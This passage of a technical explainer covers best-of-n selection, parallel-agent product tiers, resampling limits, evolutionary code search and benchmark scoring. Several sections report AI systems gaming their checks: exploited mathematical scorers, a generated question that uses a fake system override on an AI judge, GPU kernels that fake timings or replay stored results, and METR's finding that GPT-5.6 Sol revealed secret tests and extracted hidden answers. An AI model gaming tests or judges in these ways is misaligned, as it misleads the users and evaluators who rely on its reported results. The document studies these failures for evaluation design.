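The app also collected a more direct signal by asking users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on these ratings too. Selecting for replies likely to get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while selecting for four-star replies made no clear difference (1.2%, ±2.5). The top rating may carry little information, since 84% of ratings were four stars. It is also possible that the replies people like best are not the ones that keep them talking. The team does not report whether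 any form of selection raised the ratings themselves.

The measure of conversation length also excludes the heaviest use. The team averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages, because a few very long ones would have made the average unstable. Of the 531,044 conversations the app recorded on that day in October 2022, about 6,400 ran to more than 500 messages and about 530 to more than 5,000. If selection encouraged compulsive use, the effect would be easiest to see in these long conversations.

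A chatbot can be engaging without being a good conversationalist. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot designed for long-term engagement, scored 31% on Meena's measure of sensible and specific replies, against 56% for Mitsuku, a hand-built chatbot. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that the test conditions put XiaoIce at a disadvantage and suggest that the measure misses qualities such as empathy.

Chai's selection worked by its own standards, since both the proxy and retention went up. The trial didn't measure users' interests, so it is unknown whether the selection served them. Higher engagement at the expense of those interests would be a Goodhart effect, which could be present even at four candidates, because a scorer that measures the wrong thing can do harm from the first few draws.

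### What OpenAI and xAI disclose about parallel tiers

A parallel-thinking tier is a paid setting that runs several reasoning processes or agents at once and returns one answer. An agent here is a running copy of a model that can take many steps and use tools such as web search. Vendors reveal more about some tiers than others.

xAI launched Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025 as a more expensive version of its Grok 4 model. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* describes it as using multiple agents, without giving a number. A month later, OpenAI released GPT-5 pro. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that it is the company's GPT-5 reasoning model in a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", meaning parallel computation at inference. This description fits a vote, a learned score or synthesis equally well, and OpenAI did not disclose the number of parallel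 runs.

xAI's *Multi Agent*, the developer documentation for a beta version of Grok 4.20, describes a choice of 4 or 16 agents. In some software, developers choose through the reasoning effort setting, where "low" and "medium" start 4 agents and "high" and "xhigh" start 16.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced a family of models, with Sol as the flagship, and introduced a setting called ultra. Ultra coordinates four agents by default, and OpenAI also ran some tests with 16. Developers can build something similar through OpenAI's API. The number of agents is less fixed there, because the model can start another agent on its own and developers can use instructions to influence when it does.

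The same announcement offers GPT-5.6 Sol Pro for "the highest-quality results on complex tasks". Mint's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra explained* lists a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship that OpenAI released in September 2026. Their names suggest that both work like GPT-5 pro, but this is only an inference.

| Tier | Launched | Parallel agents or runs | How it produces one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
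| Grok 4 Heavy | July 2025 | Several | Unknown |
| GPT-5 pro | August 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Grok 4.20 multi-agent | In beta | 4 or 16 | A leader agent writes it |
| GPT-5.6 ultra | July 2026 | 4 by default | A primary agent writes it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

Other companies offer similar products, including Google's Gemini Deep Think and the agent swarms in Moonshot AI's Kimi, so 16 may not be the limit across the market.

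### Picking and synthesis

Chai's app picked one reply and showed it unchanged, whereas the two recent systems that OpenAI and xAI have described combine the work of several agents. In Grok 4.20, the agents discuss the user's question and share their findings, and a leader agent combines the discussion into a final answer. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes a primary agent that divides a task among subagents, which work in parallel and return their output "for final synthesis". OpenAI says ultra works this way in ChatGPT.

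Neither description includes a numerical score or an arg max, so the best-of-n values of 0.64 nats for 4 candidates and 1.84 for 16 are useful for comparison but do not limit these systems. They would be limits if a leader copied its preferred draft, because that would be best-of-n with its own preference as the score.

The agents may be dividing up the work rather than producing rival answers. OpenAI first presented ultra as a way of using subagents "to accelerate complex work", and xAI describes agents that specialise in searching, analysing data or synthesising findings. If a user asks for a comparison of four companies and each agent researches one of them, every part of the report comes from a single attempt and nothing has been selected. The extra work may still make the answer much better than one agent would have managed in the same time.

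Other tasks probably involve something closer to selection. When agents look for an obscure fact, each can follow a different lead, and the primary agent needs to recognise which one has found it. Such a fact is often easy to check once found, so a few parallel searches and a reasonably careful primary agent could do well.

The usual argument for Goodhart effects is weaker when a leader agent synthesizes drafts, because the agent is not maximizing a score. Increasing the number of drafts from 4 to 16 therefore does not automatically push its output further towards an extreme. The argument still partly applies because the leader can misjudge the drafts. It may favor the most confidently worded one, or treat a claim as confirmed because several agents repeat it, even though copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

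Outsiders would struggle to measure how much a leader changes. xAI shows only the leader's tool use and final answer. It encrypts the other agents' work, which developers can pass back to continue a conversation but cannot read. There is also no obvious baseline, because xAI offers the multi-agent version as a separate model optimised for coordinating agents.

Whether a product picks one answer or synthesizes several also affects safety testing. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations for GPT-5 pro because it considered the results for the ordinary GPT-5 reasoning model strong proxies. If GPT-5 pro picks one of n independent answers, picking can multiply the rate of unsafe answers by at most n. On one set of prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards, 0.5% of the ordinary model's answers were unsafe. With four candidates, the rate could reach at most 2%, and only if the selector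 chose an unsafe answer whenever one was available. A reasonable selector would more likely reduce the rate. But the limit depends on n, which OpenAI has not disclosed, and it does not hold if GPT-5 pro uses synthesis. OpenAI may well be right, but testing GPT-5 pro itself would have provided better evidence.

### How much the extra agents help

The published gains are modest. The table uses the companies' own results to compare a single agent with the parallel setting. The last column gives the share of the single agent's failures that the parallel setting eliminated.

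| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Parallel setting | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 88.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 91.9% (ultra) | 28% |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 90.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 92.2% (ultra) | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Demonstrating security flaws in software | 71.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 74.3% (ultra) | 11% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 38.6% (Grok 4 with tools) | 44.4% (Grok 4 Heavy) | 9% |

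Ultra used four agents for its scores and failed about one Terminal-Bench task in 12. If the agents had made four independent attempts at each task, each with an 11.2% chance of failing, and the primary agent had always recognised a success, ultra would have failed about one task in 6,400. Some tasks are too hard for the model, so further attempts also fail. Agents that divide a task between them do not make four full attempts at it, and the primary agent may overlook a correct result.

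On BrowseComp, running four agents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by more than the change to a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, did. Mint's table lists Sol at 90.4% and Astra at 91.5%, while Sol's four-agent ultra setting scored 92.2%. OpenAI credits the 92.2% to "GPT‑5.6 Sol" in the text of its announcement, but the results table shows that it belongs to ultra. A customer who uses Sol in its ordinary setting should expect something closer to 90.4%.

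Access to tools raised Grok 4's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 25.4% to 38.6%, more than twice the further gain from Heavy's extra agents. xAI measured these scores internally, and they had not appeared on the exam's public leaderboard when Scientific American reported them.

OpenAI reports, based on simulated delays, that parallel agents reach better results in less time, while xAI warns that 16 agents take longer than 4. Both could be right, since dividing a task saves time but a lead agent may have to wait for the slowest agent.

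### Prices and access

At launch, Grok 4 Heavy was part of a subscription costing $300 a month, ten times the price of ordinary Grok 4. The price is a poor guide to the number of agents, because the subscription included other research tools. Developers who use the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20 pay for every token the lead agent and the other agents process, including reasoning the developers never see.

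OpenAI offers ultra, its four-agent setting, to Pro and Enterprise subscribers in ChatGPT Work, its product for office tasks. In Codex, its coding tool, ultra is available on the Plus plan and above. Plus costs $20 a month, according to Infobae's *Todo sobre GPT-6 Astra de OpenAI* (2026), so ordinary subscribers can afford ultra, at least for programming.

The Pro models cost more. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro was for Pro and Enterprise subscribers, and Astra Pro is also available on Business plans. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard model went first to a limited set of organisations and then to all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, gives two prices for the Pro plan, $100 and $200 a month. OpenAI has since added a third at $500, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI запускає новий тарифний план за 500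 доларів*. It mainly offers a much faster version of Astra and usage limits 25 times those of Plus. It includes the Pro models, like the cheaper Pro plans, so the extra money seems to buy speed and volume rather than stronger selection on each answer.

Token prices help explain why the number of agents stays low. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30 per million output tokens at launch. If each agent writes 20,000 tokens (an invented but plausible figure for a hard task), one agent costs $0.60, four cost $2.40 and sixteen cost $9.60, ignoring the cost of input. A Plus subscriber's $20 would pay for about eight requests with four agents. A thousand agents, close to the number of programs o3 generated for each contest problem, would cost $600 per answer. OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices, but they would have to be far lower for a subscription to include selection on that scale. Astra costs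 more than Sol did, at $50 per million output tokens.

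## Selecting programs by running them: coding agents and evolutionary search

Unlike chat products, coding tools give developers an easy way to select outputs, because they can run a program before anyone reads it. Coding products typically run up to about ten attempts at a task. Evolutionary search, which feeds the best programs back to the model, uses thousands or millions of samples. Selection is usually imperfect in both cases, because a wrong program can pass a test suite and a scoring program can contain a loophole.

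### Parallel attempts in coding tools

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works on a copy of the customer's code in an isolated container. In June 2025 it began offering several versions of the code for each task (Dataconomy, *ChatGPT Codex now offers multiple code options per task*, 2025). OpenAI called the feature "Best-of-N" and offered it to Plus users as well as those on more expensive plans, according to the announcement quoted in a thread on its developer forum, *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. The command-line version accepts one to four attempts (Vaughan, *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem*, 2026). The user then reviews each attempt's changes.

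Cursor is a code editor with built-in agents. According to Cursor's *2.0 · Changelog*, it can run up to eight of them on a single prompt, each in its own copy of the code. Dsebastien's *Cursor+Multi Agents* describes a command, added in Cursor 3 in April 2026, that gives the same task to several models and compares the outcomes. Mux, another coding tool, runs several agents when the user asks for them, and the examples in Coder's *Best of N* use 3, 5 and 10 agents.

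| Tool | Parallel attempts | Who chooses | Best-of-n value, at most (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1 to 4 | The user, after reading each version | 0.64 |
| Cursor | Up to 8 | The user, who can also merge versions | 1.20 |
| Mux | As requested, for example 10 | A parent agent, which synthesises a result | 1.40 for 10 |

The values in the last column do not apply to Mux's synthesis, to merged versions, or to attempts by different models.

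When a person selects, reading time probably limits n more than the cost of tokens. If reviewing one version takes ten minutes (an invented figure), reviewing four takes forty, and at some point it is quicker to write clearer instructions and try again. Some users therefore delegate the choice. In *Codex Pro suggestion to the product team*, a subscriber describes requesting four versions, pasting them into a GPT-5 conversation and asking which best fits the original request. This replaces the user's judgement with a model's, but the selection pressure is still at most 0.64 nats.

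The feature seems to have limited appeal, at least on Cursor's forum. In the thread *What's the point of multiple agents?*, one user calls it "a complete waste", and a reply concedes that comparing models on the same task "has a narrow use case". A few forum posts are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that more candidates help little when someone has to read them all.

### Retrying until the tests pass

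Much of the selection in a coding tool can happen within a single attempt. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex*, notes that the tool's code mode gives the agent an environment where it can run and test its work. An agent can write a change, run the tests, read the error messages and edit the code until everything passes.

An agent that always keeps revising its program until it passes the tests can apply stronger selection than a choice among eight finished versions. If 20% of the model's first drafts would pass, the pass/fail formula gives at least ln 5, or 1.6 nats. The true figure is larger if the revised programs differ from the first drafts that would have passed.

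Feedback also affects which wrong programs pass the tests. When a system samples programs independently, a wrong one passes a weak test by accident. An agent that has read a failing test can write code that handles only that case, or change the test if it has permission. A well-behaved model may never do either, but the loop stops at the first program that passes, however the agent produced it.

### The ceiling on resampling

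In Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, the selector is a test suite that accepts some wrong programs, and the system draws new programs until one passes. Let c be the share of single draws that are correct and pass, and w the share that are wrong and pass. The share of accepted programs that are correct is then

c / (c + w).

This formula does not depend on the number of draws. Suppose 20% of a model's programs are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass the tests. Then a quarter of all programs pass, and a fifth of those are wrong. The table shows what happens when the system stops after a given number of draws and returns nothing if no program has passed.

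| Maximum draws | No program passes | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| 4 | 31.6% | 54.7% | 13.7% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 75.5% | 18.9% |
| 100 | Almost never | 80% | 20% |

With more draws, the system returns an answer more often, but in every row one accepted program in five is wrong. A stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt would therefore be more reliable than this system, however many programs the system draws. A filter that passes one program in four also applies at most ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, of selection pressure.

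Better tests would help more than further sampling. If they cut the share of wrong programs that pass from 5% to 1%, only one accepted program in 21 would be wrong. With a sound check, such as the Lean kernel in proof search, w is zero and the ceiling is 100%.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on HumanEval and on MBPP, a similar set of short Python tasks. They used the original tests to select programs and extended versions with many more tests to judge which programs were correct. They drew at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. Weaker models had a higher rate of wrong programs that passed the original tests, and the relationship was nearly linear. Even with unlimited draws, many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models.

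A subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. In one task, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted every number to an integer, and passed because the original tests contained only integers. Other programs failed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs. The wrong programs that passed also tended to be harder to read than the correct ones, for example because they followed naming conventions less often.

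### When a wrong answer costs something

The table treats a wrong program as no worse than no program, but in practice the harm from a hidden bug may exceed the benefit of a correct program. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, each accepted wrong program a value of 0, -1, -2, -4 or -8, and a task with no passing program a value of 0. They ignored the cost of computation.

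This does not yet give a best number of draws for any one task. In the example above, an accepted program is worth 0.8 minus 0.2 times the penalty for an error, so the system should draw until a program passes if the penalty is below 4 and not try at all if it is higher.

When tasks differ in difficulty, the limit falls between these extremes. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with 80% of programs correct and 1% wrong but passing. The other half are hard, with 1% correct and 4% wrong but passing. A program that passes on the first draw is correct 94% of the time, because the task is most likely easy. If the first pass comes on the third draw, the program is correct only 51% of the time, because a task on which two programs have already failed is probably hard.

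With an error penalty of 2, the best policy in this example is to give up after two draws. Allowing more draws keeps raising the share of tasks with a passing program but lowers the expected value, which is the same Goodhart effect that false passes can cause in programming contests. From 23 draws onwards, the expected value is negative, so it would be better not to use the system at all.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern. Their tasks fell mostly into easy and hard groups, and the best number of draws was often below 10. With an error penalty of 4, it was 5 or fewer for all four models they plotted, and at high enough penalties it was zero. But for the Code Llama and Command models, the rate of false passes rose much more gradually, so the best number was much higher, especially when the penalty was low. The team could not explain the difference.

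These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, short functions, and tests written by people. Current models would presumably do much better on the same tasks, but people now give them harder ones, often in projects with incomplete tests. Agents also write some of their own tests, which may miss the same cases the code misses and may reject correct programs. The formula still applies whenever draws are independent, but c and w are rarely known for a real project.

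A developer can treat many failed attempts before a pass as a warning. Passing on the first attempt is better evidence that a program is correct than passing on the thirtieth, even though the final test report looks the same. Tools could show users how many attempts came before a pass, which would take almost no extra work.

### Evolutionary search

Unlike resampling, which starts again with each draw, evolutionary search builds on the best programs found so far. A person supplies a starting program and a scorer, code that runs each candidate and returns a number. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, the scorer measures the new versions, and the highest-scoring ones become the starting points for the next round.

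Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, was an early system of this kind. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), it found record-sized cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line, and better rules for packing items into bins. Google DeepMind followed it with AlphaEvolve in 2025. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, reproduce a comparison from the original AlphaEvolve paper:

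| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Code it evolves | 10 to 20 lines | Up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Language models | Small; larger ones bring no benefit | Benefits from the strongest available |
| What the model sees | Previous solutions | Extensive context and feedback |

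The drop from millions of samples to thousands resembles the drop in programming contests, and stronger models are probably part of the reason here too. But the number of language-model samples greatly understates how many candidates AlphaEvolve can evaluate. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, each program the language model writes is a search procedure. The program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it can, and it may try millions. It is scored by the best object it finds. A run with 5,000 language-model samples could therefore evaluate billions of objects.

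Every evaluation is another chance to find an error in the scorer, so counting only language-model samples leaves out nearly all of the opportunities for Goodhart effects.

A search can succeed with a cheap language model. On one fairly easy problem about the overlap of a function with shifted copies of itself, the cheapest way to beat the published result was to run a small model many times, for a few dollars in total. This took about twice as many calls as with an expensive model. On a harder problem, the small model never found the most elaborate constructions.

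Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36. One problem was to place as many points as possible on a 64-by-64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. An earlier AI-assisted search had reached 110 points, and its developers had spent months looking for 112. With advice about the likely symmetry of the solution, AlphaEvolve found 112 in a few days.

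Extra search is harmless on a problem like this because the proxy is the same as the goal. A program can check every triple of points exactly, and the mathematicians want to maximise the number of points.

### From research tool to production

Google also uses AlphaEvolve in production. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication, hardware circuits and compiler-generated code among its uses. In the scheduling task, ways of assigning computing jobs that waste fewer resources score higher, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. Google has also used AlphaEvolve to speed up training of its Gemini models, according to *Agentic System for Harder Problems*.

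A company can run one long search for a better scheduling rule and then use the rule millions of times, so it is worth drawing thousands of samples. The company also has time to test the best rule before relying on it. People who run computing jobs in the data centre benefit from the search, although the company draws no samples for their particular jobs.

A later project, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), applies AlphaEvolve to code that computes on encrypted data. The system compiles each candidate, scores the correct ones by speed, and returns only the top-ranking programs to the pool.

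People outside Google DeepMind can run similar searches with any of several open-source systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

Writing the scorer may be the harder part. Georgiev and colleagues needed up to a few hours, on average, to prepare a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The difference may come from the problems and from practice, since Georgiev and colleagues found that they got better at using the system over time.

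### Loopholes in mathematical scorers

Tao (2025), who worked on the same experiments, writes in the post *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve is "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the team's checking code. One problem asks for a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. The first scorer accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny rounding error. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners at almost the same point, so the scorer treated their slightly different distances as equal.

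To fix this, the team scaled every polygon to the same overall width and divided its error by the square of its shortest side. Crowding the corners together had earned high scores without any progress on the problem, but now it made the score worse. With the new scorer, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner had three equidistant neighbours, but none with four.

Another loophole appeared in the first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted, which involves the integral of a function multiplied by a shifted copy of itself. A computer usually approximates an integral from the function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a very irregular one for which the approximation gave an impossibly high score. In later problems of the same type, the team allowed only step functions, which are constant over each of a fixed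 number of intervals. They write that they would do the same if they tried the first problem again.

The team closed other gaps by checking more strictly or restricting what the search could propose:

- For cylinders that must all touch one another, the scorer required every contact to happen inside a fixed cube, which ruled out nearly parallel cylinders that seem to meet far away.
- For sets of points with no large convex polygon, any set with two points too close together, or three nearly in a line, received a score of minus infinity.
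- For the largest sofa that fits round a corner, the scorer counted only the parts that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. An earlier kind of check, at separate moments, would have let a sofa pass through the wall between them.

After the last repair, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known sofa and found new designs for variants of the problem. Tao generally advises using exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic (which tracks the largest possible rounding error), and assuming the worst case wherever a measurement is uncertain. A conservative scorer may undervalue a good solution, but that is usually less harmful than rewarding an impossible one.

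In the oddest case, the scorer contained another language model. The team had AlphaEvolve write questions for a logic puzzle, in the style of the mathematician Raymond Smullyan, in which characters may lie. A commenter on Tao's post quotes a question that got a perfect score. The question starts with a fake system override and orders the character to tell the truth, so it solves the puzzle by manipulating the model instead of by logic. A reward model or an AI judge that reads candidates as text is open to the same kind of attack.

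Most of these exploits were easy to notice because the scores were impossible or the objects were absurd. A smaller error in a scorer might produce a believable 2% improvement, which people would be less inclined to investigate.

### Faster GPU code

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a graphics chip. Faster kernels save AI companies a great deal of money. A scorer compares a kernel's output with that of a trusted version, then measures how long the kernel takes to run. Both steps have turned out to be easy to exploit.

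The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in February 2025. It used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia chips. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) summarises a later paper by Lange and colleagues, who built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in response to problems with the release. Lange and colleagues found that such systems produce kernels that pass on the benchmark's inputs but fail on other inputs of the declared type. They also excluded faulty tasks.

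*Kernel Contracts* proposes stating in advance the full range of inputs a kernel must handle and generating hidden tests from across that range. A kernel written only for the benchmark's inputs would then fail quickly. Even so, according to the paper, this would not eliminate exploitation.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collects 15 ways to cheat on such tests, drawing on public reports that include Ouyang and colleagues' (2025) post-mortem of the AI CUDA Engineer. In one, a kernel requests a block of memory without clearing it. If the block still holds the trusted version's answer, the kernel can return that answer without computing anything. In another, the kernel recognises an input it has seen before and returns a stored result.

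*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 kernels written by AI agents, or 14.5% of all submissions, for such exploits. It used runtime checks and a language model that read the code to detect them.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the timing functions so that they report shorter times | 134 | 3.3% |
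| Moving work to a queue that the timer does not record | 100 | 2.5% |
| Storing correct results during the check and replaying them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
| Others | 29 | 0.7% |

Some of the exploits are worse than others. A false timer makes the measurement meaningless, while less precise numbers may be acceptable to some users, though the task forbids them.

Selecting the fastest kernel would raise these rates. Suppose 14.5% of independent attempts use an exploit, and an exploit always appears faster than a legitimate kernel. Best-of-5 would then return an exploit 54% of the time, and best-of-20 would return one 96% of the time. The true figures would differ because real attempts at the same task resemble each other and some exploits gain little speed, but selecting among five candidates is enough to cause serious trouble if the scorer has loopholes.

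The winners therefore deserve closer inspection than the average submission. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) takes the best of five kernels for each model and problem, runs it through a hidden test suite, and compares its speed with that of a properly tuned version of the standard PyTorch software. If the kernel passes and is still faster, two language models then inspect its code for cheating that the tests missed.

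### Cheating learned in training

Exploits can come from training as well as from selection at inference. If cheating earns a high reward during reinforcement learning, the trained model may cheat even when it makes only one attempt.

Training models to write GPU code produces the same kinds of exploit as search does. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model that copied the PyTorch reference code to collect the reward for a correct answer. It also wrapped broken kernels in code that fell back on the reference when they failed. The team then gave no reward to kernels containing commands that indicated these exploits. During the training of *CUDA-L1* (2025), kernels moved work to places that the timer did not record, so the developers changed the timer to stop only after all of the GPU's work had finished. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of cheating, including defining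 kernels that the program never used.

Cheating has also made it harder to measure what leading models can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR used its suite of software tasks, which contains over 100 tasks according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

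METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and the estimate depends heavily on how those attempts are treated:

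| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement, and the highest is far beyond the range in which it considers its tasks reliable. Based on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, METR believes Sol's abilities are not significantly beyond those of other leading models, though a user who looked only at passing tests might conclude that they are.

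Selection at inference does not explain Sol's cheating, because a time horizon depends on how often a model succeeds across attempts, not on the best of several. Training is the most likely source, although METR notes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often the model cheats.

Selection on the same score would still favour cheating. If a model honestly solves a task in 20% of attempts and cheats its way past the tests in another 5%, then by the earlier arithmetic one accepted answer in five is a cheat, however many attempts it makes. If the score ranked cheats above honest solutions, that share would grow with every extra attempt.

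## Benchmark scores reported at consensus or pass@k

A benchmark score depends partly on how many answers the developer draws for each question and how it chooses among them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the o1 reasoning model scored 74% on a school maths exam with one answer per problem, 83% with a vote over 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function was used to choose from 1,000. Someone who asks the model a question once should expect about 74% accuracy on such problems.

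### Counting attempts

Pass@1 is the share of problems a model gets right with one answer each. A single run can be noisy. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which o1 took, has only 15 problems, so one lucky answer adds 6.7 percentage points. Developers therefore often average many runs, and o1's 74% is an average of 11.1 problems out of 15. Averaging reduces the noise without raising the expected score, so the result still describes a single attempt.

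Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Measuring it directly would mean drawing k answers, checking them, and repeating the exercise many times. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave a cheaper method. Draw n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

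where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. Any k of the n independent answers are themselves k independent answers, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true value on average. A benchmark's pass@k is the mean over its problems.

Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@k as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c/n is the observed success rate, gives too low a figure on average. For example, if the true success rate is 10% and n and k are both 10, this estimate averages 49%, while the true pass@10 is 65%.

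Applying the same shortcut to a benchmark's average success rate can give a pass@k that is far too high. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a pass@1 of 28.8% on HumanEval for Codex-12B, an early OpenAI coding model. If every problem had that success rate, pass@10 would be 97%. The listed pass@10 is 46.8%, and pass@100 is only 72.3%, because the model solves some problems almost every time and others hardly ever.

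The choice of k can also change which model scores higher. In the same survey, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 leads a 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama at pass@1, 47.0% to 43.3%, but trails it at pass@10, 74.9% to 77.4%. The survey collected its scores from different papers, so differences in testing may partly explain gaps this small.

Consensus (cons@k) and reranking by a learned score also use k answers but return only one, so a developer can report either result as the score of a complete system that has no access to the answer key.

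### One problem scored each way

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) drew 200 solutions to one AIME problem from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correct answer, 601, appeared once, and a wrong answer, 1, appeared 124 times.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 1 correct in 200 | 0.5% |
| Pass@10 | 1 − C(199, 10) / C(200, 10) | 5% |
| Pass@200 | At least one of the 200 is correct | 100% |
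| Consensus of 200 | The answer 1 has 124 votes | Wrong |
| Reranking of 200 | The solution giving 601 has the highest score | Right |

Gemini itself produced the scores in the last row by checking each solution many times. It scored the correct solution at 98% and scored every solution that reached the answer "1" at 36% or lower.

The 100% estimate for pass@200 is less reliable than it looks. If the true success rate is 0.5%, another set of 200 solutions would contain no correct one 37% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. Drawing many more than k solutions makes the estimate vary less.

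Pass@k involves no selection, because the grader finds the correct answer with the answer key. A user who received ten of these solutions would have a 5% chance of having the right answer among them, and would still need to recognise it. Choosing one at random would give a 0.5% chance of being right, the same as pass@1.

If a product has a checker that can recognise a correct candidate, such as a Lean kernel or a good test suite, it can try up to k candidates and return the first that passes, so a user gets a correct result about as often as the pass@k score indicates. The ARC-AGI-1 benchmark provides a partial checker. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must supply the missing half of a new pair, so a program that fails to reproduce the examples must be wrong. *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, describes how Ryan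 Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per puzzle and checked them against the examples. He scored 43%, while GPT-4o's ordinary baseline was 5% on one set of puzzles and 9% on another. His method also differed from the baseline in other ways, so sampling may not explain the whole gain.

Random guessing can produce a high pass@k on questions with few possible answers. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, offers four options per question, so 16 random guesses would include the correct one 99% of the time.

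### What voting added to o1

OpenAI's announcement of o1 opens by ranking the model among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME. That rank is based on a score of 13.9 out of 15 (93%), which o1 reached only when OpenAI used a learned scoring function to pick from 1,000 answers per problem. Customers could not yet use o1. The version OpenAI released that day, o1-preview, averaged 44.6% with one answer per problem.

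Using a learned score to choose from 1,000 answers applies up to 5.9 nats of selection pressure. At about that strength, Cobbe's verifier for school maths was already making results worse, but OpenAI's scorer eliminated nearly three quarters of o1's single-answer failures. OpenAI gives no results for reranking other numbers of answers, so the best number could be lower or higher than 1,000.

Voting helped much less consistently, as the appendix to the announcement shows:

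| Model and test | One answer | Vote of 64 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 13.4% | +4.1 |
| o1-preview, AIME 2024 | 44.6% | 56.7% | +12.1 |
| o1, AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 83.3% | +8.9 |
| GPT-4o, GPQA | 50.6% | 56.1% | +5.5 |
| o1-preview, GPQA | 73.3% | 78.3% | +5.0 |
| o1, GPQA | 77.3% | 78.0% | +0.7 |
| o1, biology questions in GPQA | 69.2% | 68.4% | −0.8 |

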